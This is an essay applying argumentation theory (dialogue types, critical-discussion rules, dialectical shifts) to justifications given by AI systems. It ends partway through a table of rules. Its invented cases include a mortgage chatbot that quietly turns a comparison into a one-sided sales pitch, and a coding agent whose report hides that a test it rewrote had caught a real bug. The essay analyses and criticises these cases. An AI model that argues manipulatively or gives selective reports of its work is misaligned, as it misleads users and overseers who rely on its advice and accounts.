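# Telling good-faith reasoning from eristic persuasion in AI-generated justifications

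## Good-faith argument, eristic argument and AI justifications

AI systems give reasons for much of what they produce. For example, a chatbot may explain why it recommends one medicine over another, or a coding agent why it deleted a file. A justification is any set of reasons that an AI system gives for an answer, a recommendation or an action, whether in its reply or in its written reasoning. Some justifications leave room for a good objection to change the outcome, while others serve only to pressure the listener to agree.

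Philosophers, linguists and communication scholars in the field of argumentation theory have long studied the difference between good-faith reasoning and eristic argument. Someone reasoning in good faith argues so that the merits of the case can decide the outcome, even against them. Eristic argument, from the Greek *eris* (strife or quarrel), aims to win, or to seem to win, regardless of the merits.

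Suppose an AI assistant recommends that a homeowner replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and the homeowner objects that the house is old and draughty. The assistant might reply, "That could change my answer. A heat pump usually sends cooler water to the radiators than a boiler does, so a house that loses heat quickly may stay cold in January. I'd suggest getting a heat-loss survey first. If the loss is too high for the pump, you could insulate before you switch, or keep the boiler." Or it might reply, "Homeowners who have looked into this properly no longer worry about that. You're free to keep the boiler, of course, if you feel comfortable defending that choice to your family in a few years."

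The heat-loss reply addresses the objection, names a finding that would overturn the recommendation and tells the homeowner how to get it. The reply about well-informed homeowners contains no information about draughty houses. Instead, it implies that anyone who repeats the objection has not looked into the matter properly and will have to explain themselves. This reply is courteous and its conclusion may be right, but it is at fault because it makes the advice harder for the homeowner to test.

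### Six kinds of dialogue

Whether a move in an argument is fair depends partly on what the conversation is for. A threat to walk away is normal in haggling over a car and out of place in a discussion of whether a bridge is safe. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built a classification on this idea in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*. Each of their six dialogue types has a starting situation, an aim for each party and a goal that the parties share. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reproduce the scheme, which comes to this:

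| Dialogue type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by talking |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, and a need to cooperate | Get the best deal for oneself | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof, or destroy one | More knowledge, and agreement on it |
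| Deliberation | Something needs doing | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide what one knows | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional settling of the relationship |

Krabbe points out in *Meeting in the House of Callias* (2001) that the participants in a persuasion dialogue have opposed aims, since each wants to convince the other, even though the shared goal of the dialogue is to resolve their dispute. So a person can argue hard for one side and still be arguing in good faith.

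Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* includes a seventh type, discovery dialogue, in which the question emerges only as people talk. Real conversations also mix the types and move between them, which theorists call a dialectical shift. A question to a chatbot normally opens an information-seeking dialogue of the subtype known as expert consultation, in which one party wants to hear what the other knows or appears to know. At that point, the assistant gives reasons mostly to explain. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, reserve the word "argument" for reasoning that meets doubt or conflict, and by that standard the assistant's opening advice about the heat pump was hardly an argument. The homeowner's objection turned the conversation into a persuasion dialogue.

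### The four stages of a critical discussion

A critical discussion is an idealised form of persuasion dialogue in which people resolve a difference of opinion on the merits under agreed rules. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst put it at the centre of their approach, pragma-dialectics. From that point of view, van Eemeren and Garssen describe argumentation as a way of overcoming doubts about a standpoint or criticism of it. The discussion has four stages, and ten rules govern how the parties behave.

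In the *confrontation* stage the parties establish what they disagree about. Here, the assistant holds that a heat pump suits this house, and the homeowner doubts it. In the *opening* stage they settle who has to defend what, and which facts and standards they both accept, for instance that the living room must reach 20 degrees in January and that a survey can measure heat loss. In the *argumentation* stage they exchange arguments and criticisms. In the *concluding* stage they determine the result. Either the assistant withdraws or amends the recommendation, or the homeowner gives up the doubt.

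Few real conversations go through these stages in order, and people leave many of the steps unspoken. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) presents the model as a tool for reconstruction, which an analyst can use to find moves that the speakers left implicit. For example, an analyst who looks for the opening stage in the reply about well-informed homeowners finds that the reply treats as common ground the very claim the homeowner has just disputed, that draughts are nothing to worry about.

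Ordinary speakers already seem to hold norms similar to this ideal, and Krabbe and van Laar cite quantitative research that supports this. Krabbe and Walton's colleagues therefore have an empirical answer to the objection that it is high-handed to hold people to an ideal they never agreed to.

### What "eristic" has meant

In antiquity, "eristic" was an insult. *Dialectic And Eristic* (Dufour, 2014) begins with a remark by the historian Theodor Gomperz that nobody ever called himself an eristic. Protagoras was happy to be a sophist and Socrates saw himself as a dialectician, but people applied "eristic" only to others. The classicist Edward Schiappa searched an electronic collection of Greek texts, and his evidence points to Plato's writings as the source of the word.

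Socrates also spent much of his time refuting people, so refutation alone could not separate dialectic from eristic. Dufour notes that Plato's *Theaetetus* distinguishes the disputant who makes fun of an opponent and trips him up as often as possible from the dialectician who is in earnest and corrects the other person only when necessary.

In the *Euthydemus*, translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924), the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus practise the disputant's art, and neither ever lets an answer count against him. Dionysodorus argues that nobody can speak or think falsely. Socrates asks whether he really believes this or only wants to say something startling, and Dionysodorus tells Socrates to refute him. Euthydemus then says that refutation is impossible if nobody speaks falsely, so Dionysodorus cannot have asked for it. Socrates asks what the brothers,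 who advertise lessons in virtue, have to teach if nobody ever makes a mistake. Dionysodorus calls him an old dotard for remembering what they said at the start.

Aristotle was more systematic and sorted the arguments people use in discussion into four kinds, which Krabbe and van Laar set out. Didactic arguments start from the principles of a branch of learning, and dialectical arguments from generally accepted opinions. Examination arguments test somebody who claims to know a subject, starting from that person's own views. Contentious or eristic arguments start from opinions that only appear to be generally accepted, or their conclusions only appear to follow from such opinions. Aristotle likened eristic arguing to foul play in athletics by people who will do anything to win. He distinguished the eristic arguer from the sophist only by motive. Both use the same arguments, but the eristic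 arguer wants to look victorious, while the sophist wants to look wise and make money from it.

Schopenhauer, writing in 1831, thought that almost everyone who disagrees with another person assumes the other person is wrong. Dufour is less pessimistic about the consequences, since stubbornness is sometimes useful. For example, defenders who refused to accept the evidence against a convicted person have later found new evidence and reopened the case.

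In 2010, the Dutch philosopher Jan Albert van Laar described eristic discussion as a game that two disputants play in front of an audience. Its purpose, in the words that Dufour quotes, is to find out who is "the most capable, smart and artful" at devising arguments and criticisms. The audience judges who is winning, so each disputant tries to appear both reasonable and forceful enough to be beating the opponent, whether or not either is true. Van Laar compares such arguments with those in a student's examination paper, which show the examiner what the student can do and need not convince the examiner of anything. But disputants must still appear somewhat reasonable, because a speaker who is obviously unreasonable does not look effective either. Good eristic argument therefore looks like good argument to the audience.

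Krabbe and van Laar write that, in reasoning generally, a speaker can use the same step from premises to a conclusion to persuade, to explain, to extend what a group knows, or, polemically, to intimidate or impress. The polemical speaker keeps up the appearance of giving good reasons but mainly wants to make the other person back off.

Dufour thinks the modern accounts treat eristic argument too much like a sport, because they assume that both sides know which game they are playing and are bound by the same rules. In the *Euthydemus*, the brothers have young Clinias agree to answer only yes or no, but they refuse when Socrates later tries to ask questions of his own. They use Clinias more than they compete with him. Dufour keeps the word "eristic" for this warlike kind of argument, which can be "hard, stubborn and concealed", and calls open contests with common rules "antilogic", another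 Greek term.

A person asking an AI assistant for advice is more like Clinias than like a politician in a televised debate, because the user has not agreed to a contest and may be unable to tell that one is under way. But AI training has a counterpart to Van Laar's scoring audience. Developers train many assistants partly on ratings of their replies, and a rater with a minute to compare two replies can easily end up scoring how reasonable and how convincing each one looks.

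### Persuasion, error and rudeness

Eristic argument is easy to confuse with persuasion. Walton defines rational persuasion by four conditions: the listener does not yet accept a claim, the speaker presents an argument for it, the listener accepts every premise, and the argument is valid by criteria the parties fixed at the start. The listener must then accept the claim unless he or she can bring further arguments against it. Good faith depends on this chance to object. The heat-loss reply may well persuade the homeowner, which is fine because it leaves room for a counter-argument.

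One-sidedness is sometimes acceptable. In a persuasion dialogue, according to Walton, each participant presents only the information that helps its own thesis and leaves the rest to the opponent. In deliberation, a participant has to be willing to share information and preferences with the others. An AI adviser should not select facts as a debater fairly would, because a user who wants help with a decision cannot supply the missing half of the case.

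Eristic argument is different from false argument, since sincere arguers make mistakes and eristic arguers are sometimes right. Aristotle's examples are attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square of the same area. Hippocrates' attempt failed, but Aristotle did not count it as contentious, because it worked from the principles of geometry. He called Bryson's attempt sophistical, even if it succeeded, because it did not proceed from anything specific to geometry. Dufour similarly concludes that eristic argument can do without fallacies (arguments that look sound but are not), so counting fallacies does not measure it.

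Of the three, rudeness is the easiest to confuse with eristic argument, because quarrels are the most familiar eristic dialogues. But a rude reply can still answer the question. "Obviously it won't work, your tank holds forty litres and you use ninety" is unpleasant, but it gives the homeowner figures to check, which the courteous reply about well-informed homeowners does not.

The same confusion affects surveys. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) reports on 286 American undergraduates who rated, from 0 to 100, how well each type of dialogue described their own way of arguing. Persuasion ranked first, with a mean of 82.39, and eristic dialogue ranked last. Students who admitted to eristic habits tended to score higher on inappropriate arguing and antisocial verbal aggression. But the eristic scale contained items such as "I try to vent", which would identify people who quarrel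 but not those who manipulate smoothly. The study also notes that the ranking roughly matches what Western cultures consider desirable. As Gomperz would have expected, people tend not to describe themselves as eristic, and there is little reason to expect better evidence from asking an AI system whether it argues in good faith.

### Public commitments and private motives

If eristic arguers do not confess, and if Aristotle's eristic and his sophist use the same words for different reasons, then judging motives would require knowing what people privately think. Argumentation theorists mostly do not attempt this. Krabbe and van Laar consider only external, public reasoning and exclude mental reasoning. Pragma-dialectics makes this a principle, called externalisation, under which the analyst works with what speakers have committed themselves to by speaking. In formal models of dialogue, each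 party has a commitment store, a record of what it has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Walton describes one such model in which the store holds only what a participant has publicly accepted, and all participants can see each other's stores.

Good arguments can come from bad motives. Walton and Macagno discuss a conversation about acid rain in which Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Her directorship gives Bob a reason to check her claims, but it does not make any of them false. Her conduct in the discussion would count against her if she defended her view and never gave any weight to arguments for the other side.

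This approach suits AI systems unusually well because commitments do not depend on whether a system has motives or how reliable its own reports of them are, and researchers disagree about both. Once an assistant has told the homeowner that its recommendation depends on heat loss, the homeowner can hold the assistant to that statement in its next reply, whatever went on inside the model.

The definition of eristic argument includes an aim, so an analyst who sets motives aside has to infer that aim from conduct, as the goal that a pattern of moves serves. If an arguer repeatedly penalizes objections and never says what would change the conclusion, the pattern serves winning, and the analyst need not decide whether the arguer wanted to win. The method cannot detect sincerity or its absence, so a disputant who cared only about victory but kept every public rule would pass as a good-faith arguer.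 For someone deciding whether to act on advice, this limitation is less serious than it sounds, because an arguer who answers each objection and gives way when beaten has supplied most of what good faith would have supplied, except for anything the arguer withheld.

### When nobody answers back

AI justifications differ in how easily anyone can object to them. Answers to users come closest to conversation, since the user can object in the next message. An agent's account of its actions, such as a coding agent's note on why it rewrote a test, comes after the work, which the reader usually did not watch. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, has no second party. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, it looks most like a solitary inquiry or deliberation.

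People also assign a model a side and ask it for a speech, as in a classroom debate. Walton and Krabbe treated debate as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue before a third party. The one-sidedness deceives nobody as long as the audience knows the side was assigned, but the same speech could deceive a user who had asked for advice.

In *The Limits of the Dialogue Model of Argument*, Blair (1997) doubts whether a theory of dialogue can tell us anything about a text that nobody interrupts. He ranks exchanges by how much arguing a single turn may contain, from Socratic exchanges in which the answerer says only yes or no to those in which one turn holds an entire case, with several lines of argument, support for the premises and refutations of rival views. When turns are short, each speaker has to respond to what the other has just said, and Blair calls these arguments duets. He calls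 an argument a solo when a turn can hold a whole case, so that the speaker decides which objections to answer and which to pass over.

Several rules of critical discussion are hard to apply to a solo argument. One forbids misrepresenting what the other side left unsaid, which means little when the other side is a crowd with conflicting opinions. Another concerns shared starting points, but a solo arguer often cannot know what the readers accept. A third sets conditions for a conclusive defence, and a letter to the editor of 200 to 400 words is too short to meet them. For Blair, Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* is in dialogue with Hume only metaphorically.

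By this standard, a model's nine-paragraph answer to one question is a solo argument, and the model selected the objections in it. Blair's case against applying the full set of rules to such a text seems like common sense, but it does not follow that the text escapes criticism. Blair himself holds that all argument is dialectical, even without dialogue, in that it involves doubt or disagreement between at least two sides. He says we expect solo arguers to behave as though they were in dialogue with an actual, possible or ideal audience. Krabbe likewise observes that a series of speeches often reads like a conversation between their authors. Walton credits the logician Ralph Johnson with the idea of a "dialectical tier", the part of an argument in which the arguer meets obligations to the other side.

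A reader can therefore judge a one-way justification by whether it addresses the objections an informed opponent would raise or only the weak ones. This judgment should take length and audience into account. In an introductory lecture, teachers leave out many qualifications that a journal article would need, and Blair denies that this makes the lecture's arguments poor. Similarly, a short answer to a layperson is not eristic just because it omits qualifications.

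Unlike with a text by Kant, an evaluator can put a missing objection to most AI systems and see how they reply. This is harder with chains of thought, because a question asked afterwards produces a new text and does not continue the old one. With advice to users, a follow-up question takes little effort and is often the only way to tell good-faith reasoning from eristic persuasion. In the homeowner's case, the same recommendation could have led to either reply until the homeowner mentioned the draughts.

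## Testing whether a discussion has turned into arguing to win

The homeowner's objection about draughts shifted the conversation from information-seeking to persuasion, which was fine. But when engineers discussing whether a bridge is safe start insulting each other, they stop learning about the bridge. In 1992 Walton proposed a test for telling acceptable shifts from unacceptable ones, which an analyst can also use on conversations with AI systems.

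### Walton's test

The test is a series of questions reproduced in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?* (Žagar, 2018). What was the original dialogue supposed to be? What has it become? Does the new dialogue support the goals of the old one, at least leave room for them, or block them? Did both parties agree to the change, or did one of them make it alone or force it on the other? The analyst looks back and judges the change by the goals and standards of the original dialogue. A shift is illicit if it defeats that dialogue's purpose.

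Looking back matters because almost any move suits some type of dialogue. Walton and Macagno describe a union leader who argues for a pay rise and adds that the workers may strike, which would be disastrous for everyone. The president of the board replies that his colleagues would sooner close the shop. This is normal in bargaining, but if the two were supposed to be working out whether the workers deserve a rise, they have stopped doing so.

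*Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) analyses a hospital case in which a discussion changed in a way that neither served its original goal nor had both sides' agreement. A 63-year-old woman with peritonitis refused the immediate surgery she needed. Her family told the surgeon that she was behaving abnormally and that they would blame him for her death if he did not operate. They had been deliberating about her treatment, but the threat turned the discussion into a negotiation over the surgeon's own interests. Those interests had no bearing on whether to override her refusal, and the surgeon did not accept the change.

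### Sudden, gradual and embedded shifts

Some shifts are abrupt. In one of Walton and Krabbe's examples, people finish a negotiation, then meet in a bar and start arguing about football. This shift does no harm because the negotiation is over. In a gradual shift, which Walton calls a *glissement*, one dialogue slides into another, and there may be no single remark that marks the change.

An embedded shift is a detour that helps the original dialogue. In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, Walton gives the example of a legislature debating whether to build a dam. Members call in engineers, ecologists and accountants because they cannot decide sensibly without knowing what the dam would cost and how it would affect the river. Embedding can also help when a conversation is stuck. Walton and Macagno discuss a building contractor who proposes foundations two feet deep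 when the owner expected five. The contractor argues that it is the owner's turn to give way because he gave way over the steel girders. The owner declines to trade and asks about government standards, the foundations of nearby buildings and the risk of earthquakes. Once they have the answers, they can go back to negotiating.

A shift of flavour is weaker than any of these. The type of dialogue stays the same but takes on elements of another, as when one party to a persuasion dialogue starts behaving like an expert. The rules can also become stricter within a single type. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes loose discussions in which the participants begin to insist on exact definitions and explicit premises, after which either finds it harder to take anything back.

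AI assistants often embed one kind of dialogue in another, for instance when they ask how old a house is before recommending a heating system. A gradual slide into arguing to win is more worrying, because a user may not notice it.

### John Turner's question

Walton applies the idea of a shift to an exchange in the Canadian House of Commons on 19 December 1989. Finance minister Michael Wilson was preparing a goods and services tax. During Question Period, opposition leader John Turner said the tax contradicted everything the Conservatives had promised at the last election. He listed seven promises: the tax would be revenue-neutral, the provinces would cooperate in introducing it, it would appear on sales slips, it would be easy to administer, it would not cause inflation, income tax rates would fall, and a surtax on middle incomes would go. Turner then asked why Wilson, if he really wanted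 to control the deficit, did not apply the tax to the Conservatives' campaign lies, which he said would make the deficit "disappear overnight".

Prime Minister Brian Mulroney objected that no question had been asked. Wilson said he had not heard one either, only "needless abuse", and that if they were going to debate the tax, they should have a debate.

In Walton's view, the dialogue was supposed to be a debate on the tax, and Turner's remark, though phrased as a question, was a quarrelsome personal attack that contributed nothing to it. Wilson did not agree to a quarrel, although Walton notes that it is tempting to answer such an attack with another. Walton concludes that the shift to a quarrel was fallacious and that the ministers were right to call the question abuse.

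This verdict is open to doubt. Walton himself says that debaters want to persuade a third party, that parliamentary rules can be highly permissive, and that a debate may allow emotional arguments of doubtful relevance. *The Rhetorical Audience In Public Debate And The Strategies Of Vote-Gathering* (1998) treats political debate and critical discussion as separate genres with different norms, for much the same reason. By those standards, Turner's joke was ordinary debating, and the shouts of "Hear, hear" suggest that some members took it that way.

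The seven promises were also relevant. Anyone could check them against the tax, and if the minister had broken his word, voters had a reason to doubt his present assurances. The abuse is in the closing question, which no minister could have answered. When Walton and Macagno return to the case, they quote only that closing part, which makes the speech much easier to condemn. An analyst therefore needs the whole speech, and should decide what kind of debate it belongs to before calling any of it a quarrel.

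### A comparison that turns into a sales pitch

Suppose Maria is buying her first flat and asks the chat assistant on a lender's website how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a tracker, whose rate moves with the central bank's. The assistant explains both accurately. When she asks how much tracker payments have changed in the past, it describes the two years in which they rose fastest. When she asks what other people do, it replies that most first-time buyers like to know what they will be paying. Then she asks what happens if she sells the flat early, and the assistant writes, "That only matters if you're already planning to leave, and it would be a shame to lose this rate, which ends on Friday."

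Maria began an information-seeking dialogue, but by the end the assistant was arguing for the fixed rate. This shift kept her from getting the information she wanted. She asked about charges for leaving early but did not learn that fixed rates usually have them and many trackers don't, which is one of the main differences between the two products. The assistant also didn't mention the years in which tracker payments fell. She never agreed to hear a case for the fixed rate, because the assistant didn't tell her it was making one.

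It is hard to say where the shift happened. Citing the two bad years does answer her question about past changes, and the remark about first-time buyers may well be true. Only the last reply would look wrong on its own. An analyst can detect the shift by reading the replies together and seeing that each choice of facts favoured the same product.

The assistant could still have recommended the fixed rate if it had first told her about the charge and asked whether she wanted a recommendation. If she had said yes, they would have moved openly to a different kind of dialogue, and she would have known to treat the next message as one side of a case.

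### Who decides what the conversation was for

Walton's phrase "supposed to be" leaves open whose expectations count. With an AI system, the main evidence comes from the user's request, the operator's instructions and the product itself. The operator is the company that builds the model into its product, and users usually cannot see its instructions. The evidence from the product includes its name, its labels and where people come across it.

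The argumentation theorists Walton and Macagno have met this problem in human dialogue. They concede that an analyst cannot tell from the dialogue types alone which shifts are legitimate, and must also consider the speakers' roles, social constraints and what the speakers take for granted. In Macagno's example, a mother can tell a child to do the homework or lose video games for a week, but a teacher cannot. Similarly, a remark that a rate ends on Friday is normal from a salesperson but suspicious from an independent adviser.

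The request, the instructions and the product are usually consistent. But if a lender has told its assistant to steer buyers towards fixed rates while the button that opens the chat reads "Ask our mortgage guide", I would not go by the hidden instruction.

Maria can agree only to a purpose she knows about, so the purpose of the discussion depends on what she could reasonably gather from her request and the page in front of her. An operator can narrow the conversation openly, for example by telling users that the assistant covers only the lender's products. A secret instruction may explain why the assistant started selling and who is responsible, but it does not change why Maria asked for help.

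Visitors to a lender's website know the lender wants their business, just as people in a car showroom expect a sales pitch. Maria should therefore not count on hearing about a rival's cheaper tracker, but she can still expect a straight answer when she asks about a charge. The type of product can also make one-sidedness more acceptable. In an app for debating practice, a user who asks about the case for nuclear power probably wants an opponent.

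Agents that act on a user's behalf raise the same issue when they report on their work. A developer who asks a coding agent what it changed wants information. If the agent uses its report to defend rewriting a test and leaves out that the old test had caught a real bug, it has replaced information with persuasion. There may be no earlier conversation to compare the report with, so an evaluator has to identify the original type of dialogue from the developer's instruction.

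### Declared advocacy and hidden bias

A student who asks for an essay in favour of banning cars from city centres has agreed to a one-sided argument, and the one-sidedness serves the purpose of the request, so there is no illicit shift. The same applies when people assign a model a side in a debate, because the set-up calls for the model to defend that side. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) introduces PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate British politics. Each speaker receives a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint and has six kinds of move, including claiming, asking why, conceding and retracting. The debate ends when a speaker concedes or retracts a claim, or when the turns run out.

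The student has consented to a selective choice of facts but not to invented statistics, which would spoil the essay for any honest use. That consent can also end, as when the student reads the essay and asks, "Is that actually true, though?" The student is now seeking information, and an assistant that keeps arguing against cars is playing a role the student no longer wants.

Walton's account of bias deals with undeclared advocacy. Macagno explains that an advocate supports a view but is disposed to weigh the evidence on both sides fairly, whereas a biased arguer starts from an interest and lacks that disposition. A typical example is a news report that supports one party to a controversy and omits the other's viewpoint. Readers take it for information when it is one side of a persuasion dialogue. Macagno reads the American Tobacco Institute's arguments against smoking restrictions similarly.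 They appear to help settle a question by evidence, but the institute's goal is to win and to protect the companies that finance it.

It is easy to accuse someone of having a hidden purpose, though. Walton and Macagno present the acid rain conversation between Bob and Wilma, the coal company director, as a case of biased argumentation. A year later, Macagno uses the same conversation to show that Bob's accusation against her is fallacious. Knowing that Wilma is a director isn't enough to decide between these readings. Likewise, a lender has an interest in nearly everything its assistant tells Maria, so an analyst has to check the replies to see whether that interest has shaped them.

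### Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's objections

In *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007) give the most thorough criticism of the shift test. They agree with Walton that whether a move is fallacious depends on its context, but doubt that shifts between dialogue types are the right way to capture this.

They complain that Walton names two criteria, goals and agreement, without explaining how to apply them or whether either is necessary or sufficient. They also find a counterexample in his own work. Two cyclists, Doug and Karen, are having a critical discussion when Karen switches to talking about what to do. She seems to make the change alone, and Walton treats it as legitimate, so agreement cannot be necessary.

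Walton and Macagno, writing in the same year, consider a shift licit if it either maintains the main goal of the original dialogue or has both parties' agreement on a new goal. This would allow Karen to change the dialogue by herself as long as she did not frustrate the discussion. But this rule is hard to reconcile with what they write about the pay dispute. They say the president accepts the new context when he answers the union leader's threat with another, yet they still call the leader's threat a fallacy, so agreement must mean more than answering with a threat.

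*Argumentation based modelling of embedded agent dialogues* (2006), a computer science paper, formally defines necessary and sufficient conditions for starting and accepting a licit shift. These conditions apply to software agents that attach specially structured supporting information to their arguments, which people talking to a chatbot do not do.

The test also looks circular. The analyst has to identify the new dialogue, and often the only evidence for it is the suspect move. In Turner's case, the analyst treats his attack as evidence that the dialogue had become a quarrel, then calls the attack improper because it began the quarrel. Even the theorists Walton and Macagno have trouble identifying the new dialogue. In one of their examples, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?" They first call this a shift from negotiation to persuasion,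 and later in the same paper call it a shift to eristic dialogue.

An analyst can avoid this circularity by first establishing the original type of dialogue from evidence that came before the suspect move, such as Maria's first question and the label on the button. The analyst can then ask whether the later replies helped her compare mortgages, without having to classify the new dialogue.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also question what the notion of a shift adds, since an analyst can simply point out that a threat is out of place in a persuasion dialogue. They are right about single moves. Wilson, for example, could complain of abuse without a theory of quarrels. Slides are harder to handle this way, because most of the assistant's replies to Maria were unobjectionable one by one. A defender of the simpler view could answer that the assistant broke a rule as soon as it left out the years when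 payments fell. But a debater may leave out such facts, and the omission is a fault here only because Maria wanted a comparison. The analyst can therefore do without the word "shift" but still needs to know the purpose of the conversation.

Their last worry is that the theory gives offenders an excuse, because someone accused of a fallacy can claim to have been proposing a new type of dialogue that allows the move. For example, the assistant might tell Maria that it was only making the case for the fixed rate. Walton's backward-looking test deals with this if the analyst applies it strictly, because Maria had no chance to reject the supposed proposal.

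These objections reflect a disagreement about where norms come from. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types mix descriptions of how people talk with standards for how they should. They apply one standard, the critical discussion, to all argument. Real practices such as court cases and parliamentary debates affect only how an analyst applies it. For example, the criteria for a legitimate appeal to authority differ between a court, where a lawyer can cite a legal code, and a political debate.

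### Standards inside a quarrel

The disagreement matters most once a conversation has become eristic. Walton holds that an argument is good to the extent that it contributes to the dialogue's goal. He and Krabbe write that in an eristic discussion "an outrageous fallacy may be the best and most successful technique" for persuading an audience. Together, these claims suggest that a fallacy stops being a fault when everyone is arguing to win.

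Van Laar rejects this conclusion. He considers the objection that judging a quarrel by the rules of critical discussion is like judging a wrestling match by the rules of a dance contest. He answers that anyone who presents an argument, even in a quarrel, thereby claims that it is reasonable. This means claiming that it meets the correct standards, regardless of what the speaker thinks those are, so an analyst may judge it by the best standards available. Van Laar takes these to be the rules of critical discussion.

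Other types of dialogue can add duties to these rules. People who join an inquiry or a deliberation take on a duty to cooperate more closely. Eristic discussion adds no duties and, on van Laar's view, cancels none. Recognising an eristic discussion still helps the analyst know what to expect. In particular, silence is poor evidence of agreement, because people may let a doubtful claim pass for fear that a failed challenge will make them look foolish.

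This seems right for AI systems. A user who starts a quarrel does not entitle the assistant to argue badly. The point about silence also applies to shifts. Maria did not protest when the assistant began to favour the fixed rate, but she may not have noticed, or may have felt she knew too little about mortgages to object.

### Making shifts explicit

Much of the difficulty would disappear if speakers announced their shifts. Computer scientists have designed systems in which software agents must announce theirs. *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) arranges a conversation in three layers. The bottom layer contains the topics, the middle layer contains the dialogues about those topics, and the top layer is a control layer, in which the agents discuss which dialogue to have.

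A dialogue can start only when every participant consents, so an agent that wants to persuade another of a claim must first propose a persuasion dialogue about it. Any participant can propose at any time to interrupt the current dialogue and return to the control layer. To embed one dialogue in another, the agents pause the first, complete the second, and then resume the first where they left it.

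McBurney and Parsons illustrate this with a used-car sale. The buyer opens an information-seeking dialogue and asks which cars are available. The seller gets permission to ask about the budget, learns that it is 8,000 dollars, and lists three models. The seller then proposes three persuasion dialogues, about the importance of the car's make, engine condition and number of previous owners. The buyer agrees and accepts the argument about make, but rejects engine condition as a criterion, because only the seller can judge it without taking the engine apart, and prefers mileage. When they also disagree about previous owners, the buyer proposes a negotiation and offers to accept number of owners in place of the car's age if the seller accepts mileage in place of engine condition. The seller agrees.

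Every shift in this conversation is open and voluntary. Oddly, though, the two settle an argument about which criteria matter most by making a trade. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that not everyone considers it valid to embed a negotiation in a persuasion dialogue, and they leave the choice to the participants. Settling the question this way is reasonable for a buyer who knows it is a trade, but it would be a poor way to establish whether mileage predicts breakdowns.

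The software specialists Simon Wells and Chris Reed built a similar rule into a pair of formal systems for persuasion and negotiation, which Walton discusses. A party that wants to move from persuading to negotiating has to ask, and the other party can agree or continue the current dialogue. Nobody can claim afterwards to have made a proposal that isn't in the record, which closes the loophole that worried van Eemeren and Houtlosser.

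These systems assume good behaviour, however. McBurney and Parsons list eristic dialogue for completeness, then set it aside and assume that their agents are reasonable and cooperative. The gap remained in 2024, when *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, a survey by Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, listed eleven dialogue types and cited an example from the literature for every one except eristic. An agent could also announce an information-seeking dialogue and then choose its facts to persuade. A control layer cannot prevent this, but it does record what the agent said it was doing, so an analyst can check the agent's replies against that record.

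### A usable criterion

A reduced version of Walton's test withstands these objections. The analyst first works out the conversation's purpose from what the user asked and could see before the suspect passage. The analyst then checks whether the later replies, taken together, make that purpose harder to achieve. If they do, and the user did not knowingly accept a different purpose, the shift is illicit. The analyst does not have to identify the new type of dialogue, and staying silent or replying in the same manner does not count as acceptance by the user.

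An illicit shift is not always eristic. If the assistant had answered Maria's question about selling early with a long history of central banking, it would have obstructed her comparison without trying to win. Obstruction is evidence of arguing to win when it keeps favouring one side, as it did when the assistant chose the worst years for trackers and then dismissed a question about the drawbacks of a fixed rate.

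The criterion also works only when a discussion shifts into arguing to win. Some conversations are disputes from the first message, for example when a user opens by telling the assistant that it is wrong about vaccines. If the assistant argues unfairly from its first reply, there is no shift to detect, so an analyst has to judge its argumentative moves directly.

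## The rules of critical discussion as a checklist

An analyst can check each move in a conversation against the rules of a critical discussion, even when the conversation starts as a dispute. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) gives the latest wording of the ten rules, which form a code of conduct for reasonable argument. In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of these rules, because breaking a rule makes it harder to resolve a disagreement on the merits.

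### The ten rules

Suppose Dana owns a café and an AI assistant has advised her to stop taking cash. She doubts the advice because many of her older customers pay in cash. The table paraphrases each rule and gives an invented example of the assistant breaking it, along with the evidence an analyst would need to detect the breach.

| Rule | What it requires | Invented breach | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
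| 1. Freedom | Let the other party put forward views and doubts | "Only owners who are scared of technology still raise that." | The sentence alone |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend a claim when asked to | "Trust me, this will pay for itself." | The conversation: had Dana asked for reasons, and did she get any? |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only views the other party has actually put forward | "You think nobody wants to pay by card, which is plainly untrue." | The conversation: Dana said only that some customers use cash |
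| 4. Relevance | Support a claim with arguments that bear on it | "I want your café to thrive as much as you do, so go cashless." | The sentence alone |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Own up to your unstated assumptions, and don't invent the other party's | "I never said your café was like a supermarket." | The conversation: the assistant had argued from what supermarkets gained |
| 6. Starting point | Don't misstate what both parties accept | "Since we agree that your regulars all carry cards, the rest is easy." | The conversation: Dana never agreed to this |
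| 7. Validity | Reasoning that is spelled out in full must be logically valid | "If staff were stealing cash, the till would be short. It is short, so they're stealing." | The sentences alone |
| 8. Argument scheme | Use suitable kinds of argument, and apply them correctly | "A famous chef says cash will be gone in five years." | Outside facts: did the chef say so, and does the chef know about payments? |
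| 9. Concluding | Give up a claim whose defence has failed, or a doubt that the other party has answered | "You're right that card fees would wipe out the saving. I still recommend it as a way to save money." | The conversation |
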